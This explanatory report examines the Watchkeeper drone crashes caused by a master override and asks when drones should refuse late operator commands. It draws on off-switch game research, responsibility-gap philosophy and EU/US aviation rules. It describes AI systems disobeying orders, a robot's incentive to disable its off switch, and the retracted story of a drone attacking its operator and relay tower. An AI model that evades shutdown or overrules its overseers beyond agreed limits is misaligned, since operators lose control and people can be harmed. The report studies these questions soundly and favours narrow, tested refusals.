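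The Defence Safety Authority (2016) called the decision to use master override premature and found no evidence of a formal assessment of its risks. The authorising officer had not put on a headset, so he could not discuss the problem fully with the crew. He had taken a general course on authorising flights but had not been trained to authorise Watchkeeper flights, which the inquiry counted as a contributory factor. The inquiry also noted that crews of the Royal Air Force's Reaper drones routinely seek advice from their superiors and from industry before acting.

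The inquiry identified the flawed software as a direct cause of the crash, along with the cloud and the use of laser readings at the connect point. The manufacturer gave the laser altimeters' effective range as 1 to 50 metres, so they could not have measured the true height from 110 metres. The software also did not compare the laser readings at that point with the height from satellite positioning or air pressure, either of which would have shown an error of about 100 metres. A Fire Scout helicopter drone had crashed in 2000 after a similar false height reading.

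Master override then removed two chances to recover. The timeout would have ended the approach and cleared the false touchdown, as it had on the second approach. The check for disagreement between the altimeters would have done the same at 41 metres, 21 seconds before the nose-down command. If the crew had been able to disable only the timeout, the altimeter check would still have saved the aircraft.

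The override also disabled more than it needed to. An abort both broke off the approach and reset the aircraft's status. The crew wanted the aircraft to keep descending despite the timeout, but they had no reason to keep a false touchdown on record. A safer override would have blocked only the break-off, so that the aircraft could have continued its descent with its status reset to "in air".

### What the displays showed

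The crew did get some clues. "Air Jump" appeared briefly on the second and third approaches, and "Land Status Timeout" appeared on all three. The software displays "Air Jump" only after registering a touchdown, so seeing it at more than 300 feet was alarming for someone who knew the landing logic. Without that knowledge, a crew member could easily have taken it for another false warning caused by the cloud.

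The investigators had to ask for a detailed description of the logic, and the manufacturers let them read the specification only under supervision. A crew probably could not have worked out the logic from their reference cards in the few minutes between approaches.

The crew could still abort manually for 57 seconds after the false touchdown, but they had no clear reason to. Once the nose went down, they had about a second and a half to respond. No operator could reliably recognise the problem and act in that time, even without link delay.

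### WK031

The earlier crash, of WK031 at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014, involved a civilian crew from UAV Tactical Systems, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. FlightGlobal reported that the crew had taken precautions because of the weather, and that the software registered a landing while the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet up. The aircraft then pitched nose down, as WK006 did a year later.

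WK031's false touchdown happened much later in the approach than WK006's. If the laser altimeters gave unreliable readings near the runway while master override was on, the software stopped using them and began checking for a touchdown at 20 metres instead of 1 metre. The wider range allowed for errors in satellite height, but it also left more time for a sudden movement in the air to pass the motion tests. According to the WK006 inquiry, WK031 crashed after a false touchdown in this range.

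In the first crash, master override weakened the height test, and in the second it disabled the aborts that would have cleared the false touchdown. Adding a height comparison at the connect point would have addressed WK006 but not necessarily WK031, because a satellite height of 5 metres falls within a 20-metre window. The inquiry recommended changing the software so that it could not register a touchdown or start its post-landing actions while the aircraft was in the air.

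The Army resumed flying in March 2015, five months after the first crash. That month, a Thales presentation recommended master override when going around might increase the risk to life. WK006 had gone around twice without trouble, so its third approach does not seem to have been such a case. The official report on the first crash, *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016), was published in August 2016, nine months after the second crash.

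A third Watchkeeper, WK050, came down in trees near West Wales Airport in June 2018. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135* places the accident in the initial climb but relies on unofficial sources, so the entry is not good evidence about the landing software or the overrides.

### When an override is worth the risk

WK006 could have stayed in the air for hours, but a small drone in an emergency may have only a minute or two. In this invented example, a drone is about to land when its software refuses because the camera has detected a person. The operator looks at the video and thinks the shape is a bush. If the drone leaves for another site, the risk that somebody gets hurt is 6%, mostly because the battery may run out. Landing here carries a risk of 1% if the shape is a bush and 50% if it is a person. If p is the chance that it is a person:

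risk of overriding = p × 50% + (1 − p) × 1%

This is less than 6% as long as p is below about 10%. The operator should therefore override the refusal only if they are at least 90% sure that the shape is a bush. If the battery is healthy and going to the other site carries a risk of only 1.5%, they need to be about 99% sure.

The crew of WK006 were closer to the second case. Another go-around would have had little downside, so they needed to be very confident that the software had nothing useful left to detect. Two aborts with identical timeouts could not justify that confidence, because they showed that the same problem had occurred twice but not whether it was harmless.

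The operator's estimate of p also depends on what the drone reports. They can check a message such as "person detected 4 metres north of the landing point" against the video, but "landing aborted" alone gives them nothing specific to check. Even with the more detailed message, an operator watching delayed video may correctly identify a bush but miss a person who has walked up to it since the frame was captured.

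### Operators of highly automated flights

An operator with less flying to do might seem to have more attention for such judgements. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) observed certified drone pilots on test flights between hospitals, cancer centres and test ranges in upstate New York. The flights varied in autonomy, and at the higher levels the aircraft could handle complex operations without the operator intervening.

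With more autonomy, the drones flew for longer, used less energy per minute of flight and kept closer to their planned points. They also flew more slowly, and their overall efficiency fell. The operators' performance changed little, and neither did their situation awareness (how well they noticed and understood what was happening) change much.

This is weak evidence that autonomy leaves operators just as ready to step in. The study included only a few highly autonomous flights and a small group of similar operators, which the researchers suggest may be why they found so few differences. Keeping track of a routine flight is also easier than recognising that an automatic protection is wrong. The earlier research that the study reviews had mixed results. Operators who mainly monitored the aircraft became less aware of its situation in some work, while feedback and requests to confirm decisions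 made operators more aware in other work.

In the Global Hawk crash of 2021, the pilot also needed to know that the drone would not descend normally until the pilot cut the link. This condition was hidden, and an operator could reasonably assume that keeping a link open was safer. With a message that the link was preventing the descent, the pilot would have known what to change.

### What an override control should tell its user

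Before an operator disables a protection, the control should show exactly which checks will stop working. While the override is on, the display should show how long it will last and what status the aircraft's software has recorded. The third approach of WK006 shows how much difference this could make:

| What the operator needs to know | What happened on WK006 | What the display could have shown |
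|---|---|---|
| What the override disables | The control labelled "altitude deviation" disabled the ground-proximity check | "Ground-proximity abort off" |
| How long it lasts | The override stayed on through all three approaches | "Off for this approach only" |
| What status the software has recorded | "Air Jump" appeared briefly, 57 seconds before the dive | "Touchdown registered; satellite height 99 m" |

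The last message would have been the most valuable because it shows two incompatible facts together. Even a crew that did not know the landing logic could see that an aircraft 99 metres up has not landed. The message should stay on the screen until the conflict ends, and the display should recommend a manual abort while there is still time.

If the software can produce that message, it can also reject the touchdown itself, which would be better still. The display matters most when the software cannot tell which measurement is wrong. A bad satellite height and a good laser reading would produce the same conflict, and a ground team watching the runway might be able to tell which one was right.

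An override should also expire by default. If it lasts for the whole flight, the operator may forget it and leave it on in conditions it wasn't chosen for. ArduPilot's battery failsafe has this problem because it can stay off for the rest of a flight once the operator has cancelled it. But a protection that returns halfway through a landing could abort it at a dangerous point, so an override should end when the approach ends, not after a fixed number of seconds.

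The operator also has to make the choice early enough. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.119 Mode selection and switching* (2022), part of a European standard for automatic landing on crewed aircraft, allows no manual changes below 500 feet in normal operation except disengaging the system or going around. WK006 was below that height when its landing sequence began. Its crew had selected master override about four minutes earlier, so they had time to read a full list of what it disabled.

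Crews need a procedure for overrides even when the display is clear. After a large cargo drone, the Malloy T150, lost control during changes of flight mode in 2023, Britain's accident investigators recommended that operators define any safety feature they rely on and include procedures for it, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *AAIB investigation to Malloy Aeronautics T150*. An override procedure should state when the crew may use the override, whom they should ask first if there is time, and which signs should make them abort. On WK006, one such sign would have been any message about a touchdown or bounce while the aircraft was still high above the runway.

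## Whether an aircraft should disobey a late command

A drone that obeys every late command will sometimes land on ground that has become dangerous since the operator saw it. If its software can refuse commands, the drone will sometimes reject a correct one because its sensors could not detect the reasons for it.

### A field that fills with people

Suppose a drone with a failing battery is near a school. The operator sees an empty sports field on the video and orders a landing there. The command arrives five seconds after the camera took the image the operator saw, and in that time a group of people walks onto the grass. The drone's camera detects them, and its software picks a car park 15 seconds away as the best alternative.

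Override is easy to defend here because the drone has the newer picture, and the operator would probably withdraw the order after seeing it. Asking the operator would also use another five seconds of battery charge, but the drone could set off for the car park while it asks. The shortage of time justifies acting before the answer arrives, but it does not justify ignoring the answer.

The case against override is that the operator may know something the camera cannot show:

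- A football match next to the car park is about to end, and the crowd will walk through it.
- The drone is carrying a defibrillator, and the people on the grass are standing around somebody who has collapsed. The operator chose the field because of the casualty.
- The camera software has been mistaking the shadows of the goalposts for people all afternoon, and the field is actually empty.

With the football crowd or the casualty, the drone is right not to land on the people but wrong to choose the car park. In the casualty's case, it should land a safe distance away on the same field. The refusal itself is a mistake only in the case of the shadows. The camera therefore gives the drone a good reason to avoid a particular spot, but a much poorer basis for choosing another.

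Another objection is that disobedience makes it unclear who is responsible for an accident. If the drone flies to the car park and hits somebody, the operator did not choose that site and may have had no time to stop the landing. But obedience doesn't solve this problem, because if the drone lands among the people on the field, the operator chose the site but could not have seen them when giving the order.

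### How long a command stays good

A simple model shows how the age of a command could affect the choice. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The drone obeys while:

p × e^(−kt) > r

The operator judges the scene on the screen correctly with probability p. The facts behind the decision change at a rate of k per second, and the picture is t seconds old when the command arrives, so the chance that nothing relevant has changed is e^(−kt). In this model, any change makes the command wrong. The drone's own choice is right with probability r.

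With p = 0.95, r = 0.80 and k = 0.02 per second, the longest acceptable age is:

t = ln(p ÷ r) ÷ k = ln(0.95 ÷ 0.80) ÷ 0.02 = 8.6 seconds

The limit depends heavily on the scene and on how good the drone's software is:

| Case | k | r | Oldest command to obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.02 | 0.80 | 8.6 s |
| Busy park | 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.7 s |
| Empty farmland | 0.002 | 0.80 | 86 s |
| Better software | 0.02 | 0.90 | 2.7 s |
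| Worse software | 0.02 | 0.60 | 23 s |

With a five-second delay, the operator's command still has an 86% chance of being right, so under the model the drone should obey. In the school example, the drone would then land among the people on the field. The model uses only the average chance that something has changed, but the camera can show whether this particular field has filled with people.

An age limit is therefore a poor test for anything the drone can observe. Sending the time of the operator's picture with the command would be better, because the software could then compare the site at that time with the site now. Age matters more for facts the drone cannot check, but many of those change slowly. A flooded paddock will still be flooded in ten seconds. If the same value of k applies to the flood and the pedestrians, the drone could discard a warning about the flood because the pedestrians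 have moved.

### Errors in the drone's own estimate

The value of r is an estimate of how often the drone is right, and it comes from either the drone's own software or its developers' tests. If the estimate is 80% but the drone is right only 60% of the time, the age limit for commands would be set at 8.6 seconds when it should be 23, and the drone would wrongly reject commands between those ages.

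Errors also tend to cluster in unfamiliar scenes. Suppose the drone is right 90% of the time in five scenes out of six, but only 30% of the time in the sixth, which looks unlike its training images. Its average is still 80%, but the limit should be 2.7 seconds in the familiar scenes and 58 seconds in the unfamiliar one, so 8.6 seconds is wrong for both. Unfamiliar scenes may be more common in use than in testing, because an emergency can bring a drone down in an unplanned place. The drone most needs the operator's help in these scenes, but an overconfident estimate would lead it to reject the operator's command.

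The two mistakes may also differ in cost. With costs included, the drone should obey while:

(1 − p × e^(−kt)) × cost of wrongly obeying < (1 − r) × cost of wrongly refusing

If wrongly obeying is twice as bad as wrongly refusing, the limit falls from 8.6 to 2.7 seconds. If it is five times as bad, the drone should refuse even a command that arrives instantly, because a 5% chance of the worse mistake outweighs a 20% chance of the milder one. If wrongly refusing is twice as bad, the limit rises to 23 seconds. Landing on a crowd is usually far worse than making an unnecessary detour, but a drone that detours on a nearly empty battery can fall onto another crowd.

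### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper in AI safety, analyses when a robot has reason to accept a human's decision. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to produce the best result for the human but is uncertain how much the human values the action.

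The main result assumes that the human is rational, meaning that they allow the action exactly when it is beneficial. Waiting for the human's decision is then never worse than acting alone, and it is strictly better if the robot's estimate gives some chance to both good and bad outcomes.

A drone can get a better result on average by asking an operator before it lands. Suppose, with invented numbers, that landing in the car park has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −30, while landing at a reserve site is worth 0. Landing in the car park without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2 on average. Asking an operator who knows which case applies raises the average to 0.8 × 10, or 8, because the drone then uses the reserve site in the bad case.

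The advantage shrinks if the operator makes mistakes. If the operator gives the right answer with probability x, in both the good case and the bad one, asking is worth 14x − 6. That beats acting alone only when x is above 57%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for a human who makes random errors, assuming that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve:

incentive to wait = variance × responsiveness − |expected value| × chance of being overruled

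Variance measures the robot's uncertainty about the action's value. Responsiveness is how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its value increases. A random veto has no responsiveness, so when the action's expected value is not zero, the veto can only do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a veto to a lightning strike that switches the robot off.

The paper doesn't model delay, but an old command has a similar effect to a human error. As the scene changes, the operator's answer depends less on the current value of the landing, so the drone has less reason to wait for it. If the answer has nothing to do with the current scene, the drone has no reason to wait.

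Two of the game's assumptions fit a drone badly. The game always allows switching off, but a drone in the air has to land somewhere, so the example uses a reserve site in place of the off switch. The game also attaches no penalty to waiting. In the car-park example, asking an operator who is right 95% of the time raises the average value from 2 to 7.3, so the drone should act without asking if the wait adds more than 5.3 in battery risk.

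In the game, the human's decision is also the robot's only new source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might have reason to disable the switch, gather information and then decide for itself. A drone's camera is one such source.

Designers should not make a robot as uncertain as possible about what the human wants, because a very uncertain robot is of little use. It loses more of its usefulness when it has more actions to choose from, as a drone does with many landing sites. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which restates this balance, a robot has less reason to accept being switched off when it is very sure what the human wants and expects the human to be irrational.

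*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyses a later version of the game and finds that the human has no incentive to lie to the robot. But an honest command can be out of date, so the aircraft still needs to check it.

### The drone that attacked its operator

In 2023, a story spread that a US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit. In his account, the drone had learned to destroy missile sites and attacked its operator for interfering. When its trainers taught it not to attack the operator, it attacked the communication tower that relayed the operator's orders.

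Hamilton later said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military, though he still called the outcome plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation took place, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023).

The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone behaves. As a thought experiment, it describes the kind of machine Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn about, one with a fixed goal that gains nothing from a human's order to stop. A landing drone that refuses to descend onto a person is following a safety rule and has no goal it could achieve better by cutting the link.

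### When an order may be a mistake

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that takes a series of orders from a human who knows what they want but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot infers the human's preferences from the orders so far, then takes the action that best fits those preferences, which may differ from the latest order.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that always obeying is the best policy only if the human always gives the best order. If the human sometimes gives a worse one, an ideal robot with a correct model of the human does better by sometimes disobeying. In the paper's simulations, with ten possible actions at each step, the robot obeyed less as it learned more about the human's preferences, and eventually it followed only the orders that were best for the human.

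The result depends on the robot's model being right. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose models left out some of the features the human cared about. These robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

A drone's landing software could easily lack an important feature, such as a label for flooded ground. If a flooded field looked flat and green, the software would then treat an order to avoid it as a mistake. The more often the operator avoided such fields, the lower the software would rate the operator's judgement, even though the problem is the missing label.

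Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect when a robot's model is missing something. The robot obeys for an initial period while its software checks how often the robot would have followed a person's first order. If it would often have rejected that order, its model is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. With ten orders in the initial period, this check improved the results of robots with missing features and did not hurt the others in the long run. A drone company could run the same check on recorded flights before allowing any refusals, though routine flights may contain few of the situations that matter in an emergency.

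The paper's case for disobedience applies more directly to mistaken orders than to late ones. In its model, the human and robot both act on the current state of the world, so an order never becomes out of date. The robot can also learn over many independent rounds, whereas a drone makes an emergency landing only once. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience in the near term.

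### When each side knows something different

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the original off-switch game so that the human and the AI each have private information. They still share the same goal, the human is rational, waiting carries no penalty, and the game lasts one round. Even so, the best policy may be for the AI to act without asking.

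In one example, an AI assistant has code that will delete files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations of versions are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code; not running it is worth 0.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
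| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should approve only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4, or 1. They do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4, or 1.75. The older code runs on version 2.0 under both policies, so the only difference is the +3 from also running it on version 1.0.

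If either the drone or the operator knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make every decision without any loss. Neither does in the school example, because only the drone can see the people on the grass and only the operator knows about the football match. Full communication in either direction would solve the problem, since the side that received the other's information could then decide.

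Garber and colleagues constructed games in which allowing the AI to send one more message changes the best policy from always asking the human to hardly ever asking, the opposite of what a designer might expect. Giving the human more information can also reduce how often the AI should ask. In a variation of the file example, the extra information raises the average value from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant now runs one kind of code without asking.

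Garber and colleagues prove that such cases exist but leave open how common they are in practice. Their results also concern the best possible policy, so improving the link to a drone with fixed rules won't make it start disobeying. The results do show that deferring more often and getting better outcomes are separate aims, so a designer has to check both.

A request can itself carry information. If the drone asks only about sites that look clear on its camera, an operator who knows this can concentrate on dangers the camera would miss. Garber and colleagues also studied a human who ignores what the request implies, and found that more private information can then make the joint result worse. Operators therefore need to know what conditions lead the drone to send a request, in addition to what the request says.

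Messages in these games arrive instantly. On a slow link, the drone's full observation would be old when the operator received it, and the operator's answer would be based on even older information by the time it reached the drone. Freedman and Gleave, whose work Garber and colleagues cite, showed that the original game's main results hold only if the robot loses nothing by getting human feedback. A drone does not meet this condition because its battery drains while it waits for an answer.

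### A refusal agreed in advance

The theory gives some support to letting a drone disobey, but mostly when its model is accurate. A narrow power to refuse depends on much less of that model than a general power to overrule the operator:

| | Narrow refusal | General power to overrule |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The camera detects a person within 3 m of the landing point | The software rates another action above the command |
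| What the software must get right | Whether a person is there | Every important hazard and the operator's reasons |
| What the drone does next | Stops descending, reports why and follows an agreed plan | Takes the action with the best score |
| How to test it | Count missed people and false detections | Test an open-ended range of situations |

In the school example, the narrow rule stops the drone from landing among the people on the grass, but does not authorise it to choose just any car park. Before the flight, the operator can approve a list of reserve sites and exclude the car park during the match. For the defibrillator delivery, the agreed plan could be to land on the nearest clear ground in the same field.

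If the aircraft refuses to land because it has mistaken shadows for people, the operator should be able to dismiss that detection while leaving the rule active, so that a real person who walks onto the field still stops the landing. On Watchkeeper, by contrast, one master override disabled every automatic abort.

A narrow rule for refusing commands will miss dangers that nobody listed, such as a horse in the field if the rule covers only people. The best argument for a broader power to refuse is that a general system might recognise that an unfamiliar animal makes the site unsafe. A reasonable compromise is to let the drone warn the operator about anything unusual but refuse only for hazards that its developers have tested. If the operator's answer cannot arrive in time, the drone obeys the command unless one of the agreed reasons for refusal applies.

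The rule also needs to cover the case where people remain on the field. The agreed plan should keep another site within reach, as a run-time monitor does, and state what the drone does if none is left. For example, the drone might steer for the emptiest part of the field while sounding an alarm. This is still dangerous, but a controlled descent gives people more chance to get out of the way than a fall does.

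### Blame without control

Whichever rule the drone follows, the operator may be blamed for an outcome they could not control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and this made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters. Early news reports still focused on human error.

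Elish argues that blame fell on the operators, while the designers and managers, who had shaped what the operators could see and do, received less attention. She does not claim that the operators made no mistakes. She develops the idea from a few prominent accidents, so her article doesn't show how often this happens. The Watchkeeper inquiry is a counterexample, since it criticised the crew's decision but also named the software as a direct cause.

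Philosophers discuss a related problem, the responsibility gap, in which nobody seems to be a fair target for blame. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains Andreas Matthias's argument that it is fair to blame people only if they had some ability to predict and control what happened. A machine that learns can weaken both prediction and control. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Matthias saw a dilemma in which society must either accept machines whose actions nobody can answer for or do without them.

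One reply is that people remain responsible because they choose to build and use the machine. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* takes this view but acknowledges that it doesn't settle which people are responsible, or whether they always can be. For a drone, they could include the operator, the company that owns it, and the developers who wrote and tested the refusal rule.

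*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* offers a more specific test, developed for autonomous weapons. At least one person must both understand the machine's limits and know that others will attribute its behaviour to them. A weapon fails the test if its programmers know the limits but expect commanders to take responsibility, and the commanders do so but overestimate the machine. A drone could fail in the same way if its developers know that it often misses bicycles but its operator does not.

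Another reply is to blame the machine. The usual argument for a responsibility gap assumes that an AI system cannot be responsible, and *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* challenges that assumption. Even if a drone could deserve blame, it could not compensate anyone it injured. A tax or compulsory insurance could fund the compensation, but *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* describes a concern that people would still want somebody to punish.

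*Find the Gap* shifts attention to the people who could answer for the harm but never have to. In a large organisation, so many people work on a system that none of them may have to face those it injures. A narrow refusal rule could help if the company names the person who approved it, because that person, unlike an operator with five seconds to act, had time to examine the rule before the flight.

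The flight record should also show when the camera took the picture the operator saw, when the command arrived, and what the drone detected at that moment. If the operator saw an empty field but the drone's latest picture showed it full of people, investigators can ask why the drone obeyed. Without those times, the record would show only that the operator ordered a landing on a field full of people.

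## What aviation rules say about human intervention

A company that designs its drone to refuse commands in narrow circumstances still needs a regulator to accept that design. Few aviation rules mention such refusals directly. The rules mostly cover the operator's ability to intervene and what the company must get approved before the flight.

EU law and most accident reports call the person who flies the drone the "remote pilot" and the person or organisation that runs it the "operator", as EASA's *What are the applicability dates under EU regulation 2019/947 and 2019/945?* explains. In this report, "the company" means the legal operator, and "operator" keeps its earlier meaning.

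### When a flight counts as autonomous

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), the EU's main rulebook for drone flights, defines an autonomous operation as one in which the aircraft "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene". This definition applies however sophisticated the software is, so a drone that chooses its own landing site is not legally autonomous as long as the operator can intervene. EASA's public explanation of "autonomous" instead depends on how the drone handles unforeseen events.

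The definition of autonomous flight sets no time limit for intervention, which matters on a slow link. With a control-loop delay of 5 seconds, an operator can influence the first 35 seconds of a 40-second descent but not the last 5. Under a literal reading, the flight becomes autonomous for those last 5 seconds. A regulator would more likely judge the flight as a whole, but the definition doesn't specify this. It also doesn't cover partial control, such as the forced landing on DJI's Matrice 4, which the operator can steer but not cancel.

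A lost link raises a similar problem, because the operator cannot intervene until the link recovers. British law has the same definition, and the UK CAA's *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions* excludes pre-programmed emergency procedures, such as an automatic return home after a lost link, from autonomous operations. The guidance does not bind EU authorities, and it does not settle every case. If the link fails and the software compares several fields to choose a landing site, the company has programmed the procedure in advance but not the destination. An authority could reasonably classify that flight as autonomous or not.

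The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, defines an autonomous aircraft as an unmanned aircraft that "does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight". Law Insider's *autonomous aircraft definition*, a collection of legal wording, lists this text and a nearly identical version. Under ICAO's definition, a drone with a working override is not an autonomous aircraft, even if its operator never uses the override. Under the EU definition, the same drone could still fly an autonomous operation if the company arranged the flight so that nobody could intervene.

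National authorities, not ICAO, approve individual deliveries. Under Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, a pilotless aircraft needs special authorisation from any foreign state whose territory it flies over.

### Where the EU permits autonomous flight

The EU has three categories of drone operation, and the rules on intervention depend on the category.

The open category covers low-risk flights that need no prior authorisation. The drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms and generally stay within the operator's sight and within 120 metres of the ground. The operator must be able to maintain control, except when the link is lost or the aircraft is a free-flight model. This rule excludes planned autonomous operations but allows a failsafe to take over when the link fails.

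The specific category covers flights that break one of these limits, including most deliveries beyond the operator's sight. The European Commission's regulation does provide for autonomous operations in this category. The company must normally name a remote pilot for each flight, but for an autonomous operation it must instead allocate the pilot's responsibilities and tasks for every phase.

One of those tasks is to discontinue the flight when continuing may put people at risk. A person who cannot intervene can't do this, so in practice the company has to assign the task to the software or design the operation so that the need never arises. The regulation requires the company to allocate the tasks but doesn't specify which ones software may perform, so the authority has to judge each proposal.

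The certified category covers the highest-risk operations, such as carrying passengers or flying over dense crowds. The aircraft and the company both need certificates, and the remote pilot may need a licence.

In the specific category, the drone's design must ensure that a possible failure will not take it outside the approved volume or cause a fatality. No landing system could prove that it meets this requirement as literally written, and *SafeLand*'s 60 flights without missing a person fall well short of such proof. The regulation also requires a risk assessment with a target level of safety equivalent to manned aviation, so the authority has to decide how much evidence is enough.

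For some common flights, the company can declare that it follows a standard scenario instead of applying for authorisation. One of these, STS-01, covers flights within the operator's sight over a controlled area in a populated place. The operator may fly only one drone at a time and must be able to maintain control unless the link is lost. If the drone might leave the approved volume, the operator must trigger the means of ending the flight. The company must first show by flight tests or representative simulations that its emergency procedures are adequate.

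STS-01 also requires a ground risk buffer, a strip of controlled ground around the approved area. For a drone of up to 10 kilograms flying as high as 120 metres, the strip must be at least 25 metres wide. The speed limit for an untethered drone is 5 metres per second. If it loses all power at that speed and a height of 120 metres, it falls for about 5 seconds, ignoring air resistance, and travels about 25 metres sideways. The minimum width therefore suits a falling drone, but one that flew on under power for 15 seconds to find a better landing place could travel 75 metres and land far outside the strip.

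### What the risk assessment asks

Companies that apply for an authorisation usually use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. EASA accepts it as a way to meet the regulation's risk assessment requirement. The company rates the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft. These two ratings determine how much evidence it must provide about the drone, the crew and the procedures.

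The company must show that the drone's control link is good enough for the planned flight and that there is a procedure for when the link is lost. Under a separate containment requirement, it must also show that a probable failure will not let the drone leave the approved volume. The evidence for this has to be stronger where the surrounding area is more crowded.

SORA distinguishes between contingency procedures, which bring an abnormal flight back under control, and emergency procedures, which limit the harm once control is lost. Returning home or landing at a prepared site is typically a contingency procedure. Landing as soon as possible, or cutting the motors and releasing a parachute, is typically an emergency procedure. Software that selects landing sites can be used in either kind of procedure. The authority can examine every site before the first flight if the software chooses among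 five surveyed sites, but it has to assess how the software chooses if any ground that looks clear is allowed.

A company can include a run-time monitor in the safety evidence it gives a regulator. The ASTM International standard F3269 describes how to use a monitor with a function that engineers cannot fully verify by ordinary methods, such as a neural network that labels the ground. The standard helps the company argue that errors in the network's output will not cause a dangerous flight. It does not give the aircraft legal authority to overrule anyone, and the company still has to persuade the regulator that the monitor's limits and its safe action suit the place where the drone will fly.

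### EASA's levels of AI

EASA also classifies AI systems by how they share work with people, and describes four levels in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The landing systems in the right-hand column are examples.

| Level | Role of the AI system | A landing system of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorts old landing pictures |
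| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decision | Marks candidate sites for the operator to choose from |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Flies to a site while the operator watches |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | Chooses a site and lands without waiting for anyone |

The second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI divides Level 2 into cooperation (2A), in which the division of tasks between the person and the system is fixed beforehand, and collaboration (2B), in which they can change it during the flight. In both, a task can belong to the person or the system, but not to both at once.

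That rule is useful for landing because the drone may receive two destinations if the operator and the software can both choose the site. Under a 2A design, the operator might choose the site until the estimated battery time falls to 80 seconds, after which the software chooses. A command that arrived with 79 seconds left would be too late, and the operator would already know the cutoff.

At Level 3, the operator can lose the power to override. An expert quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, divides the level into 3A, where people can override the system's decisions, and 3B, where they cannot. EASA's conference paper describes Level 3 only in general terms, without this division. Communication delay makes the division less clear, because a drone with a working override would belong in 3A but could finish its landing before any override reached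 it.

The second issue of EASA's concept paper covered only Levels 1 and 2, and only models that stop learning before approval. The draft third issue, on which EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August, adds Level 3 and considers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. These papers are guidance and do not by themselves permit a flight.

The conference paper also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. For a drone operator, that depends on the delay. Another question it suggests is who remains responsible for a decision when automation is advanced. EASA leaves the applicant and the authority to work that out.

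### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Where appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. At first sight, this would forbid a drone from ignoring its operator during a landing.

The duty does not apply directly to aircraft, however. The Act treats aviation, including unmanned aircraft, as one of several industries that already have their own safety law, and most of its requirements apply to these industries only through that law. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into account when it writes new aviation rules.

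EASA has begun writing the detailed rules, and in November 2025 it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). It describes them as a response to the part of the Act that contains the oversight duty. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, is based on the second issue of the concept paper, which leaves out Level 3. The first specifications are therefore likely to be a better fit for drones that an operator can still overrule than for those that an operator cannot.

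Until such rules apply, a company cannot cite Article 14 as proof that its drone must obey a late command. It also cannot treat this regulatory gap as permission to remove the override, because the drone regulation and the terms of the company's authorisation still apply.

### The American remote pilot under Part 107

In the United States, Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) rule for drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms), requires a remote pilot in command, who is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it. The pilot must be able to direct the aircraft so that it complies with the rules, and must ensure it will pose no undue hazard if control is lost for any reason.

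Part 107 allows a drone to follow waypoints or return home by itself as long as the pilot can direct it when necessary. A drone that rejected every correction during an emergency landing would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. Unlike the EU's specific category, Part 107 has no separate arrangement for autonomous operations.

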